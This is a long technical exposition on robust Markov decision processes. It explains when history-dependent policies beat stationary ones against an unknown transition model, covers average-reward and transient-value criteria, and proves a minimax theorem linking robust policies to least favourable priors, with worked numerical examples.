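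With continuous states, such as the position of a robot or the amount of stock in a warehouse, there are uncountably many histories. Tychonoff's theorem still makes the product of simplices compact, but the return is no longer continuous on it. A neighbourhood of π in this product restricts a policy at only finitely many histories. If the next state has a continuous distribution, those histories may have probability 0, so a policy can agree with π at all of them, act differently everywhere else and have a very different return. Policies must also be measurable for the expected return, which is an integral over states, to be defined. The limits that Tychonoff's theorem supplies need not be measurable.

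One remedy is to compare policies by the probability distributions they produce over whole trajectories. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) describes a 1975 theorem by Schäl, which shows that the set of these distributions is compact if the action set is compact and the transitions are sufficiently regular. But the theorem applies to one known model, whereas the robust proof needs a single notion of convergence that works for every model in U.

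Another approach is to solve a robust Bellman equation and build a policy from its solution. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, study systems in which a known function determines the next state from the current state, the action and random noise. The adversary picks the distribution of the noise. They assume that the reward function is bounded and that both it and the next-state function are uniformly continuous. The Bellman equation then has exactly one bounded continuous solution, which is the robust optimal value. To obtain a policy, they choose in each state an action distribution whose worst-case value is within δ of the best. A measurable selection theorem ensures that these choices form a measurable policy. The losses add up to at most δ/(1−γ), so with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.001 keeps the total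 loss to at most 0.01.

This construction yields near-optimal policies, but not necessarily an optimal one. It also lets the adversary choose a new distribution in every period, so it does not cover the case where one unknown model from an arbitrary set stays fixed.

Stronger assumptions can restore an exact optimum. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, assume finitely many actions, a continuous reward function and a finite number of given models whose next-state distributions vary continuously with the state. In each state, the adversary may mix these models with any weights from a closed set, independently of other states. Some stationary policy is then optimal from every starting state. With finitely many actions, the possible action distributions in each state form a compact set, so a best one exists, and continuity makes it possible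 to select one measurably.

Stability also needs a different measure of distance. If one model always sends a robot to one point and another always sends it a millimetre further, the total difference in probabilities is 2, the largest possible value. The Wasserstein distance avoids this because it measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small change in return only if nearby states have similar values. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) ensures this by requiring the discount rate to exceed a constant that limits how fast nearby states can drift apart. If the set consists of all noise distributions within a given radius of a central one, the value then changes at most in proportion to the change in radius plus the distance between the old and new centres.

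Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, applies the idea to sets built from data. The set contains all noise distributions within a small radius of the observed one, and the radius shrinks as observations accumulate. Ramani proves that the robust optimal value then converges to the optimal value under the true distribution. Ramani's earlier versions of this result, for finite spaces, required no conditions on the rewards or transitions, but the extension to continuous spaces requires some.

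## What a policy gains by using its history

A policy gains nothing from using its history when the model is known, but history can help it achieve a higher worst-case value against a static adversary, which picks one model at the start and keeps it. Every observed transition is then evidence about the same transition probabilities.

### The two-model example in full

In the two-model example, action 1 leads to the good state if p = 1, and action 2 does if p = 0. All returns below are for γ = 0.9. The best stationary policy plays each action with probability 1/2 and guarantees a return of 2.37.

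Letting these probabilities vary with time does not help. On each trip, the chances of reaching the good state in the two models still add up to 1, so the two returns still add up to 4.74 and the smaller is at most 2.37.

Now consider a deterministic policy that learns. It plays action 1 on the first trip. If it reaches the good state, it plays action 1 ever after, and otherwise it switches to action 2 for good. If p = 1, it never makes a mistake and earns the full 4.74. If p = 0, it misses the reward in period 1 and collects all the later ones:

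γ³ + γ⁵ + γ⁷ + … = γ³/(1−γ²) = 0.729/0.19 = 3.84.

Its guarantee is therefore 3.84. No deterministic policy can guarantee more, since any first action is wrong in one of the two models.

Randomising the first action closes part of the remaining gap. Suppose the policy plays action 1 with probability x on the first trip and from then on plays whichever action the first outcome has shown to be right. Its returns are 0.9x + 3.84 and 0.9(1−x) + 3.84, so its guarantee is

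3.84 + 0.9 × min(x, 1−x).

This is highest, at 4.29, when x = 1/2. The coin toss helps because the adversary must pick the model knowing the policy but not how the coin will land. After the first trip there is nothing left to randomise over.

To prove that 4.29 is optimal, we can average over the two models.

1. The smaller of two numbers is never above their average, so the guarantee of any policy is at most ½ R(π, p=1) + ½ R(π, p=0).

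2. On the first trip, the policy has seen nothing that depends on the model. If it plays action 1 with probability x, it reaches the good state with probability x in one model and 1−x in the other. The average is 1/2 for every x, which is worth 0.9 × ½ = 0.45.

3. On later trips the policy can at best reach the good state every time, which is worth 3.84.

The average return is therefore at most 0.45 + 3.84 = 4.29 for every history-dependent policy, and the policy above attains it. (The equal weights amount to a prior over the models, which the next section takes up.)

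An agent who knew the model would earn 4.74. Not knowing the model lowers the guaranteed return by 0.45, half the discounted value of one reward in period 1, and doing without memory lowers it by another 1.92. The first trip matters less as the horizon grows, so the learning policy guarantees a larger share of what an informed agent earns. That share is (1+γ²)/2, which is 62.5% for γ = 0.5, 90.5% for γ = 0.9 and 99% for γ = 0.99. The best stationary policy guarantees 50% at every discount factor.

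Such percentages depend on where we set zero on the reward scale. In the original example by Wang and colleagues, the bad state has a reward of −1, and the best stationary policy guarantees exactly 0. They did not try to prove their learning policy optimal, because they only needed it to beat the solution of the robust Bellman equation.

### When p can take any value

Suppose the adversary may choose any p between 0 and 1. With p = 1/2, both actions lead to the good state half the time, so every policy, with or without memory, returns 2.37. The stationary policy x = 1/2 returns 2.37 for every p. The robust optimal value is therefore 2.37, and learning the exact value of p would not raise it.

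| Possible models | Policy | Guarantee for γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 or p = 1 | Best stationary policy | 2.37 |
| p = 0 or p = 1 | Deterministic, learns from the first transition | 3.84 |
| p = 0 or p = 1 | Learns and also randomises its first action | 4.29 |
| p = 0 or p = 1 | Informed of the model in advance | 4.74 |
| Any p from 0 to 1 | Best history-dependent policy | 2.37 |

Adding just the model p = 1/2 to the original two, rather than the whole interval, already lowers the best guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37.

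Learning does no harm here either. If the policy that tosses a coin first and then commits to one action faces an arbitrary p, it commits to action 1 with probability p. On every later trip, it reaches the good state with probability p² + (1−p)², so its return is

0.45 + 3.84 × [p² + (1−p)²].

The minimum is 2.37, at p = 1/2, so this policy is optimal too. For p = 0.9 it returns 3.60, while the stationary policy still returns 2.37. Both policies guarantee 2.37, but the learning policy returns more for every p except 1/2.

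In both versions of the example, only the transitions out of one state are uncertain. The versions differ in that the larger set is convex, meaning it contains the mixtures of its members. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that some stationary policy is always optimal if the set is convex and compact and the transitions out of different states vary independently.

A policy can gain by using its history even when the set of possible transition models is convex. Suppose a first state leads left with probability p and right with probability 1−p, and both routes end in the same decision state. There, action 1 gives two tries at a prize of 1, each successful with probability p, and action 2 gives two tries that each succeed with probability 1−p. The same p, anywhere from 0 to 1, governs all these transitions. All routes are equally long, so we can ignore discounting. Action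 1 wins the prize with probability 1−(1−p)² and action 2 with probability 1−p². A policy that does not remember the route can guarantee only 1/2, because action 1 is worthless if p = 0 and action 2 is worthless if p = 1. A policy that plays action 1 after going left and action 2 after going right wins with probability 1−p(1−p), which is at least 3/4. No policy can guarantee more, because both actions win with probability 3/4 if p = 1/2.

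### Learning from the clock, and history in place of a coin

In the two-model example, a policy that knew only the time could not improve on a stationary one. Wang and colleagues give another example, with γ = 0.8, in which it can. The process begins in a waiting state with no reward. From there it can move to a good state, which is worth 3 in future rewards, or to a bad state, which is worth 0, and it never leaves either. The two possible models are these:

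| Action in the waiting state | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Stays | Good or bad state, probability 1/2 each |
| Action 2 | Stays or moves to the good state, probability 1/2 each | Stays or moves to the bad state, probability 1/2 each |

The best stationary policy plays action 1 with probability 3/4 and guarantees 1. A slightly simplified version of the paper's better policy plays action 1 in period 0 and action 2 from then on. It returns 1.6 in the first model and 1.2 in the second, so it guarantees 1.2. Action 1 always ends the wait in the second model, so if the process is still waiting at period 1, the first model must be true and action 2 is right. The policy formally uses only the state and the time, but together these reveal what happened earlier.

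A decision maker who is not allowed to randomise can also use memory as a substitute. Wang and colleagues mention medical treatment, where choosing at random may be neither legal nor ethical. In a third example of theirs, the process first passes through one of two states, with probability 1/2 each, and then enters an environment like the two-model one, with rewards of 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad. Here p can be anything from 0 to 1. A deterministic stationary policy always plays the same action, and with γ = 0.9 its guarantee is −3.84. A deterministic policy that remembers the first state can always play action 1 after one and action 2 after the other, which gives a return of 0 for every p. The first state gives no information about the model, so the whole gain comes from using a past random event in place of a coin flip.

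### Why unobserved rewards make memory useless

If the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, a history-dependent policy cannot guarantee more than a stationary one. The proof in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* rests on the discounted frequency

μ(s,a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(the state is s and the action is a in period t),

with the sum running over all periods t. The return is the sum over all states and actions of μ(s,a) times the expected reward for taking a in s. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore have the same return for every possible reward function.

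For any history-dependent policy with frequencies μ, there is a stationary policy with the same frequencies. It plays a in s with probability μ(s,a) / Σ μ(s,b), where the sum runs over all actions b, and it can do anything in states that the process never visits. The frequencies match because the discounted number of visits to a state s′ must equal the starting probability of s′ plus γ times the flow into s′ from all states and actions, and for a stationary policy these equations have only one solution. The stationary policy therefore has the same return for every reward function in the set, and the same worst case.

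When the transitions are uncertain, the frequencies depend on the model, so the argument no longer holds. In the two-model example, the policy that guarantees 4.29 plays action 1 on 90.5% of its discounted visits to the start state if p = 1, but on only 9.5% if p = 0. A stationary policy can match either of these shares, but not both.

The argument also depends on the agent never seeing the rewards, since a history contains only states and actions. Suppose there is one state, and one of two actions gives a reward of 1 in every period while the other gives 0. Without seeing the rewards, the agent can guarantee at most half of 1/(1−γ), which is 5 for γ = 0.9. If it sees them, it can choose its first action at random and take the better one from then on, which guarantees ½ + γ/(1−γ) = 9.5.

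As with transitions, this gain can vanish when the set is convex. If the actions may give rewards of 1−t and t for any t between 0 and 1, the adversary can choose t = 1/2, and the guarantee is 5 even if the agent sees every reward. More generally, the notes show that for convex and compact sets of reward functions, a stationary policy is optimal whether or not the agent sees the rewards.

### Exploring first and exploiting afterwards

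One transition is enough to identify the model in the two-model example, but it usually takes many. The exact optimal policy can then be very hard to find. Wang and colleagues propose an approximately optimal policy with a simple structure. They consider a static adversary and uncertainty sets that need not be convex, where the transitions out of different states vary independently.

In the first phase, which lasts n periods, the policy samples each state-action pair m times, one pair after another. For each sample, it chooses actions uniformly at random until the process reaches the pair's state, then takes the pair's action and records the next state. It uses the observed frequencies as its estimate of the model.

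In the second phase, the policy solves the ordinary Bellman equation for the estimated model and follows the solution forever. It does not guard against errors in the estimate and no longer uses the uncertainty set.

For this to work, in every possible model, a suitable policy must be able to take the agent from any state to any other in at most D periods on average, where D is the same number for all models. This assumption rules out traps, from which the agent could not return to finish exploring.

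The first phase lasts n = 1/√(1−γ) periods. As γ tends to 1, n grows without limit, so the estimate becomes more accurate, and the phase takes up a smaller fraction of the horizon, which is about 1/(1−γ) periods. For γ = 0.9999, the policy explores for 100 periods out of roughly 10,000.

Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is asymptotically optimal in the sense that

(1−γ) × [V*(U) − W(π)] → 0 as γ → 1.

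Multiplying by 1−γ turns a discounted sum into a weighted average reward per period, so by the theorem the loss per period tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The total loss may still grow. With rewards between 0 and 1, exploration can reduce the discounted sum by up to 1/√(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.9999 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999999. If the agent can earn a positive reward in every state, the ratio of the policy's guarantee to the optimal one also tends to 1.

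The theorem gives little information about moderate discount factors. The policy sets m to n/(8ZD³Aᴰ), rounded down, where Z is the number of state-action pairs and A the number of actions. For the two-model example, Z = 6, D = 2 and A = 2, so the denominator is 1,536. Even one observation per pair requires a horizon of more than two million periods, although a single trip would show which model is correct. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, so this figure reflects how crude the bound is rather than how long exploration has to take.

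According to Wang and colleagues, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates estimates of action values without building a model, can't replace this method because it needs too much data as γ approaches 1. They suggest a refined version with less noisy updates instead.

### When learning costs nothing

We can also judge a policy without discounting, by its long-run average reward per period, or by the lower limit of that average if it doesn't converge. A finite stretch of exploration then has no effect on the score. In the two-model example, an agent that knows the model can collect a reward every second period, so it averages 1/2. The learning policy also averages 1/2 in both models, because a missed reward on its first trip doesn't change the long-run average. The best stationary policy guarantees only 1/4.

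Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, proved a general version of this observation. For each model P, let g(P) be the highest average reward that an agent who knows P can achieve. The regret of a policy after T periods is T × g(P) minus the total reward it has collected. If a policy's expected regret divided by T tends to 0 in every model in U, then the policy is optimal for the robust problem, and its guarantee is the infimum of g(P) over U.

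In each model, the policy's average reward tends to g(P), the highest any policy can achieve in that model. Its worst case over the set of models is therefore the infimum of g(P), and no other policy can have a better one. The agent can guarantee as much as if it learned the model in advance. This result holds even if the set is not convex and the transitions in different states depend on each other in any way. Wang and Si give the example of patients whose genetic background affects many transitions at once.

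Whether a history-dependent policy can do as well as an agent that knows the model depends on whether it can recover from early mistakes. Suppose the first action leads to one of two states, where the process then stays forever. One state gives a reward of 1 per period and the other gives 0, and the agent does not know which action leads to which state. An agent that knows gets an average reward of 1. Any other agent has to guess and can guarantee an expected average of at most 1/2, because it learns where its action leads only after it can no longer change states.

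Wang and Si exclude such cases with a condition called weak communication. It requires every model to have a group of states within which the agent can get from any state to any other, and the process to eventually leave all remaining states for good, whatever the agent does. Under this condition, several known learning algorithms have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but this bound usually holds only with high probability. To bound the expected regret, Wang and Si run such an algorithm in stretches of doubling length, restarting it from scratch each time. If the bound fails with probability 1/√T on a stretch of length T, and failure adds at most T to the regret, then failures add at most √T to the expected regret, and √T divided by T still tends to 0.

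### The gap between learning and stationary policies

Wang and Si's earlier article, *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025), shows exactly when memory is needed under the average criterion, for uncertainty sets in which the transitions out of different states vary independently. It compares two versions of the robust Bellman equation. In the first, the agent commits to action probabilities in each state and the adversary responds with the worst transitions. In the second, the adversary commits first and the agent responds. Each equation contains an unknown average reward, g₁ in the first and g₂ in the second.

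The best worst-case value that stationary policies can achieve is g₁. History-dependent policies can achieve g₂ against a static adversary, because they can learn the adversary's choice and respond to it. This result requires the controller and the adversary to have compact sets of choices, and each must be able to move the process between any two states, whatever fixed rule the other follows. Under these conditions, a stationary policy is optimal if and only if g₁ = g₂. Otherwise, every stationary policy falls short of the optimum by at least g₂ − g₁.

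In the two-model example, g₁ = 1/4 and g₂ = 1/2, so memory doubles the guaranteed average. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, both values are 1/4, because an adversary who commits first will choose p = 1/2, which leaves the agent with no useful response.

Without such reachability conditions, the average criterion behaves much worse, and the existence proof in the last section does not apply because it relied on discounting. According to the literature review in Wang and Si's 2025 article, *Beyond discounted returns* showed that an optimal policy may not exist without discounting, even when transitions in different states vary independently. If one does exist, it may have to depend on the history.

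### What the long-run average leaves out

A long-run average also fails to reflect some losses that a decision maker would care about. Suppose there is one state, where action 1 always gives reward 1 and action 0 gives reward 0. A policy can take action 0 for longer and longer stretches and still average 1 if the share of time spent in these stretches tends to zero, even though the total reward it loses grows without limit.

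To detect this, Wang and Si define the transient value of a policy. Let g be the best guaranteed average, the infimum of the g(P). The transient value is

inf over P in U of liminf over T of E[ Σ (rₜ − g) ],

where rₜ is the reward in period t, the sum runs over the first T periods, and liminf is the lower limit as T grows. It measures how far the policy's total reward falls behind, or runs ahead of, a steady income of g per period. In the two-model example, the learning policy has a transient value of −1. An informed agent has −1/2, since rewards arrive only in every second period. Not knowing the model therefore costs 1/2 once, and nothing after that.

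Wang and Si bound a policy's transient value above by the span of the worst model's relative value function, which is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under optimal play. The transient value has no lower bound. For example, a learning algorithm whose regret in the worst model grows like √T is optimal for the average criterion but has a transient value of minus infinity.

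A policy can do better because only the worst model matters for this measure. In any other model, the achievable average is above g, so the surplus of a policy that learns the model eventually grows without limit. Wang and Si therefore begin with a stationary policy that is optimal for the worst model and switch to a learning algorithm only if the data contradict that model.

The policy proceeds in stretches of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. During each stretch, it tracks a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed transitions under a wide range of alternatives divided by their probability under the worst model. It rejects the worst model when this ratio reaches 1/ρ. If the worst model is true, the probability of ever rejecting it is at most ρ. If the test can distinguish the true model from the worst model, the expected time until rejection grows only like log(1/ρ). After a rejection,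 the policy switches to the learning algorithm until the stretch ends.

In the j-th stretch, ρ is 2^(−ζj) for some constant ζ above 1. A false alarm there costs at most 2ʲ, so false alarms cost at most 2^((1−ζ)j) on average, and these amounts have a finite sum over all stretches. The transient value is then at least

−[2^ζ/(2^ζ−1)] × span − 1/(2^(ζ−1)−1),

where the span now refers to the stationary policy in use. With ζ = 2, the shortfall is at most 4/3 of the span plus 1. With ζ = 5, it is at most 1.03 times the span plus 0.07.

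A larger ζ looks better in this formula only because the transient value is still a limit. Raising ζ makes false alarms rarer but also slows detection, so when another model is true, the agent uses the wrong policy for longer. The limit doesn't reflect this delay because the eventual surplus in that model makes up for it.

The theorem assumes a single worst model and a stationary policy that produces enough evidence to distinguish that model from the others. The two-model example has two worst models, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although its simple learning policy also has a finite transient value. Wang and Si think a tailored policy could handle any finite number of worst models. For a continuum of them, they point to a classical result on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average rewards and regret generally has to grow at least logarithmically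 with T.

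## Swapping the order of choice: the minimax theorem and the worst prior

In the two-model example, the best policy guarantees 4.29, while an agent who knows the model earns 4.74. Both numbers come from the same game, played in different orders. In the max-min problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the model that is worst for it. In the min-max problem,

inf over P in U of sup over π of R(π,P),

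the adversary picks the model first, and the agent responds with the best policy for that model. The agent then has nothing to learn, so the min-max value is simply the lowest return that an informed agent can be forced down to.

### Weak duality

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value. To prove this, take any policy π and any model P. Then

inf over P′ of R(π,P′) ≤ R(π,P) ≤ sup over π′ of R(π′,P).

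The left side depends only on π and the right side only on P, so the highest guarantee of any policy is at most the lowest return an informed agent earns across the models. This inequality, known as weak duality, holds without any assumptions about U or the class of policies.

In the two-model example the gap is 0.45, and more memory cannot close it, since 4.29 is already the best over all history-dependent policies. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, both values are 2.37, so there is no gap. Wang and colleagues show that the order of choice never matters for convex, compact sets in which the transitions out of different states vary independently . The gap can also vanish if learning does not lower the value, as with Wang and Si's learning policies under the long-run average criterion.

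### An adversary who randomises

For discounted returns and arbitrary sets, we can close the gap by letting the adversary randomise too. Suppose there are finitely many models P₁, …, P_N, and the adversary draws Pᵢ with probability wᵢ. The draw happens once, before the first period, and the agent does not see it. The expected return is

R(π,w) = Σ wᵢ R(π,Pᵢ).

If the agent commits first, the adversary gains nothing by randomising over models. A policy's average value across models is never below its value in the worst model, and the adversary can already choose that model alone. Every policy therefore keeps its pessimistic value, and the max-min value stays the same.

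If the adversary commits first, the agent now learns only the weights and must choose a policy without knowing the model. The weights play the role of a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs before any observations. The best the agent can do is the Bayes-optimal value

B(w) = sup over π of R(π,w).

In the two-model example, let w be the probability of p = 1. If the first action is the more likely one to be right, the first trip reaches the good state with probability max(w, 1−w). As before, all later trips can succeed, so

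B(w) = 0.9 × max(w, 1−w) + 3.84.

This is 4.74 when w is 0 or 1, 4.56 when w = 0.8, and reaches its minimum of 4.29 when w = 1/2. The adversary can thus hold the agent to 4.29 even when moving first, which closes the gap.

The same equality holds for any finite set of models:

max over π of minᵢ R(π,Pᵢ) = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢ R(π,Pᵢ).

The proof depends on a property of history-dependent policies that stationary policies lack.

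### Mixing two policies into one

Suppose the agent tosses a coin before the first period, follows policy π with probability λ and otherwise follows π′. This is a lottery over policies, and the coin is not part of the history. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* constructs a single history-dependent policy that is equivalent to this lottery in all models at once.

For a history h that ends in period t, let A(h) be the product of the probabilities with which π would have chosen the actions in it:

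A(h) = π(a₀|h₀) × π(a₁|h₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|hₜ₋₁),

where hₖ is the part of the history up to the state in period k. Define A′(h) in the same way for π′. (Before the first action, both products are 1.) The combined policy chooses action a after h with probability

π″(a|h) = [ λ A(h) π(a|h) + (1−λ) A′(h) π′(a|h) ] / [ λ A(h) + (1−λ) A′(h) ].

If the denominator is 0, the history cannot occur, and any choice will do.

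The formula applies Bayes' rule to the agent's own behaviour. The fraction λA(h) / [λA(h) + (1−λ)A′(h)] is the probability that the coin selected π, given the actions so far. Suppose π always plays action 1 with probability 0.8, π′ always plays it with probability 0.2, and the coin is fair. At the first step, the combined policy plays action 1 with probability 0.5. If it does, the probability that the coin selected π rises to 0.8, and the probability of playing action 1 at the next step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

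To see why this works, multiply the probabilities that π″ gives to the actions along a history. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and what remains is λA(h) + (1−λ)A′(h). The probability of the whole history is this number times the starting probability and the transition probabilities, which do not depend on the policy. Under π″, each history therefore has exactly the probability it would have under the coin toss, whatever the model. It follows that

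R(π″,P) = λ R(π,P) + (1−λ) R(π′,P) for every P.

Averaging the action probabilities state by state would not achieve this. Suppose there are two models, which differ only in which of two actions is right. In each period, the right action wins a final prize of 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns the process to the same state, while the wrong action ends the process with nothing. With γ = 0.9, always playing the same action earns 0.91 in the model where it is right and 0 in the other. An agent who picks one action at random and sticks to it earns 0.45 in both models. A stationary policy with equal probabilities chooses again at random in every period and earns only 0.32, and no stationary policy guarantees more. But if the adversary puts equal weights on the models, the stationary policy "always action 1" averages 0.45, and no other weights make the best stationary average lower. So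 if the agent may use only stationary policies, a gap between 0.32 and 0.45 remains even though the adversary randomises.

The construction is closely related to a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. A mixed strategy randomly draws a complete plan before play begins, while a behaviour strategy randomises separately at each decision. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) states the theorem as an equivalence between the two for players with perfect recall, who never forget their past moves or anything else they once knew. An agent following a history-dependent policy has perfect recall because the history contains its own actions as well as the states. An agent following a stationary policy lacks perfect recall, and in the prize example it cannot stick to its first action because it does not remember it.

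### The minimax theorem

Every policy π has a return vector (R(π,P₁), …, R(π,P_N)), with one entry for each model. Let C be the set of all return vectors that history-dependent policies can achieve. C is convex because mixing two policies gives every point on the line segment between their vectors. It is also compact because the set of policies is compact and the return is continuous in the policy. The theorem now follows from a geometric argument.

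1. Let v be the robust optimal value, the highest possible smallest entry of a vector in C. Let D be the set of vectors whose entries are all greater than v. By the definition of v, C and D have no point in common.

2. Two convex sets without a common point have a hyperplane between them (with two models, a straight line). So there are numbers w₁, …, w_N, not all zero, such that Σ wᵢcᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢyᵢ for every c in C and every y in D.

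3. None of the wᵢ is negative, because the entries of y can be as large as we like, and a negative wᵢ would then push the right side below any bound. We can therefore rescale the wᵢ so that they sum to 1, which makes them a prior.

4. Let y approach the vector (v, …, v). The right side tends to v, so Σ wᵢcᵢ ≤ v for every c in C. In other words, no policy has an average return above v under this prior, and B(w) ≤ v.

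5. B(w) cannot be below v either, since a policy that earns at least v in every model also averages at least v. So B(w) = v.

In the two-model example, the separating line is the set of points whose two entries sum to 8.57. It touches C at (4.74, 3.84) and (3.84, 4.74), which are the return vectors of the two deterministic learning policies, and at all points between them, including (4.29, 4.29).

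The argument doesn't depend on how the models are related. The transitions in different states may depend on each other in any way, and U need not be convex, because the adversary chooses a lottery over models and the set of lotteries is convex.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves the finite-horizon version differently. With finitely many states, actions and periods, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the problem is a finite game between policies and models. Von Neumann's original minimax theorem then applies. Since lotteries are equivalent to history-dependent policies, the agent's best lottery corresponds to a single policy.

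That policy may have to randomise. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the finite theorem fails without randomised procedures, as it does in the two-model example. Deterministic policies guarantee at most 3.84 there, but the lowest Bayes value is still 4.29, because for every prior some deterministic policy is Bayes-optimal.

### From finitely many models to infinite sets

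Infinite games need not have a value, even if both players randomise. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives an example in which two players each name a positive whole number, and whoever names the larger number wins 1 from the other. If one player first commits to a probability distribution over numbers, the other can name a number large enough to win almost certainly, so the first player's expected loss is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

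With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, this cannot happen in the robust problem, since nearby models give every policy nearly the same return. We can therefore approximate U by finite sets. For any distance d > 0, choose finitely many models in U such that every member of U is within d of one of them. The theorem gives a prior on these models whose Bayes value equals their robust optimal value. That value exceeds V*(U) by at most Ld, where L is the constant from the earlier stability bound. The prior is also a prior on U, so the adversary can hold the agent to V*(U) + Ld for every d > 0. By weak duality, no prior can hold the agent to less than V*(U). Hence

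V*(U) = inf over priors w on U of B(w)

for every nonempty U.

If U is compact, some prior attains this infimum. By a standard theorem, the priors from finer and finer approximations have a subsequence that converges to a prior w on U, meaning that the average of every continuous function converges. Each policy's return is continuous in the model, so its average under w is the limit of its averages under the approximating priors. This limit is at most V*(U). Without compactness, there may be no worst prior. In the earlier example where a reward arrives with an unknown probability p > 0, the robust optimal value is 0, but every prior gives a positive expected return.

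In this result, the adversary can choose any prior on U. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the order of choice still makes no difference when the adversary is restricted to a smaller infinite family, such as products of Dirichlet distributions, which are common priors for transition probabilities. A mixture of two such priors usually lies outside the family, so the adversary's set of options is no longer convex.

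### The least favourable prior

Statisticians call a prior that minimises B(w) least favourable. By the minimax theorem, the robust optimal value equals the Bayes-optimal value under a least favourable prior on U.

Priors can therefore certify that a policy is optimal. Every prior gives an upper bound B(w) on the robust optimal value, and every policy gives a lower bound W(π). If the two bounds are equal, the policy is optimal and the prior is least favourable. The last section's proof that 4.29 is optimal used this method with w = 1/2. A poorly chosen prior still gives a valid bound. For example, w = 0.8 shows that no policy can guarantee more than 4.56.

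A prior over models is different from an average of their transition probabilities. In the two-model example, averaging the models p = 1 and p = 0 with equal weights gives the model p = 1/2, in which every policy returns 2.37, whereas the equal prior gives 4.29. In both cases, action 1 reaches the good state with probability 1/2 on the first trip. Under the prior, a second trip with the same action always has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of two successes in a row is 1/2. In the averaged model, the trips are independent, so the chance is 1/4 and the agent can't use the first outcome to predict the second.

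To keep this link, a Bayesian agent has to treat the model as a hidden part of the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the result as a partially observable decision process whose hidden state is the physical state together with the unknown parameter. (A later section covers how to solve it.)

The worst prior need not be uniform. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied a bandit problem with two actions, each of which pays 1 with its own unknown probability. An adversary minimising the return would make both actions worthless, so they measured regret, the shortfall from what an informed agent would earn. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the worst prior for each probability was approximately a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution, which puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform distribution does. The worst prior changed with the discount factor and the number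 of actions. In another experiment, with 16 randomly generated models and five periods, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret did much better in the worst case than the Bayes-optimal policy for the uniform prior.

### Saddle points

A policy π* and a prior w* form a saddle point if

R(π,w*) ≤ R(π*,w*) ≤ R(π*,w)

for every policy π and every prior w. Neither side can gain by deviating alone. If U is compact, any robust optimal policy and any least favourable prior form such a pair. To see this, note that R(π*,w*) is at least W(π*) and at most B(w*), and both of these equal V*(U).

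The average return of π* under w* equals its lowest return, V*(U). If there are finitely many models, w* therefore puts positive weight only on models in which π* returns exactly V*(U). In the two-model example, the saddle point consists of the policy that tosses a coin and then learns, and the prior w = 1/2. This policy returns 4.29 in both models.

Every robust optimal policy is thus Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior, but the converse is false. When w = 1/2, the average is the same whichever action the agent tries first. The policy that starts with action 1 and then learns is therefore Bayes-optimal, with an average of 4.29, but it earns only 3.84 if p = 0.

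For a fixed policy, the average return is a straight line in w, and B(w) is the highest of these lines at each w. The policy that tries action 1 first has the rising line 3.84 + 0.9w, and the policy that tries action 2 first has the falling line 3.84 + 0.9(1−w). They cross at w = 1/2, where B has a corner. Both policies are best responses to that prior, but an adversary who sees either one can lower its return by changing the weights. Only an equal mixture of the two has the same return for every w. In experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the minimax policy was also a mixture of best responses. If all Bayes-optimal policies for the worst prior have the same return vector, each of them is robust.

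In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a Bayes-optimal policy for the worst prior has the lowest possible guarantee. The right action ends the process with a reward, and the wrong one delays the reward by one period, which halves its value because γ = 1/2. Action 1 is right in model A, with a reward of 1, and action 2 is right in model B, with a reward of 4. Playing action 1 first and action 2 afterwards earns 1 in A and 2 in B. No policy can earn more than 1 in A, so the robust optimal value is 1. The same policy averages more than 1 under any prior that gives B some weight, so the least favourable prior puts all its weight on A. Always playing action 1 is Bayes-optimal for that prior, but it earns nothing in B.

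### Wald's statistical decision theory

Abraham Wald developed most of these ideas for statistics. In Wald's problem, an experimenter makes a decision about a probability distribution, knowing only that it belongs to a given class. A decision function determines from the data so far whether to make more observations, which ones to make, and what to decide at the end. Its risk is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of the observations. Wald treated this as a game in which Nature chooses the distribution and the experimenter chooses the decision function.

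Wald's decision functions correspond to history-dependent policies, his distributions to models, and his risk to the negative of the return, so his minimax problem is the max-min problem here. Wald also noted that a lottery over decision functions is equivalent to a single randomised decision function. His experimenter only chooses what to observe, whereas an agent's actions in a Markov decision process also affect which states come next.

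The main results match as well. Wald proved that, under conditions on the losses, costs and distributions, the order of choice does not matter, a minimax solution exists, and it is Bayes-optimal for any least favourable prior. To show that such a prior exists, Wald also assumed that the class of distributions is compact. Lehmann's *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions* (1952) showed that a much weaker condition is enough when there are finitely many possible decisions.

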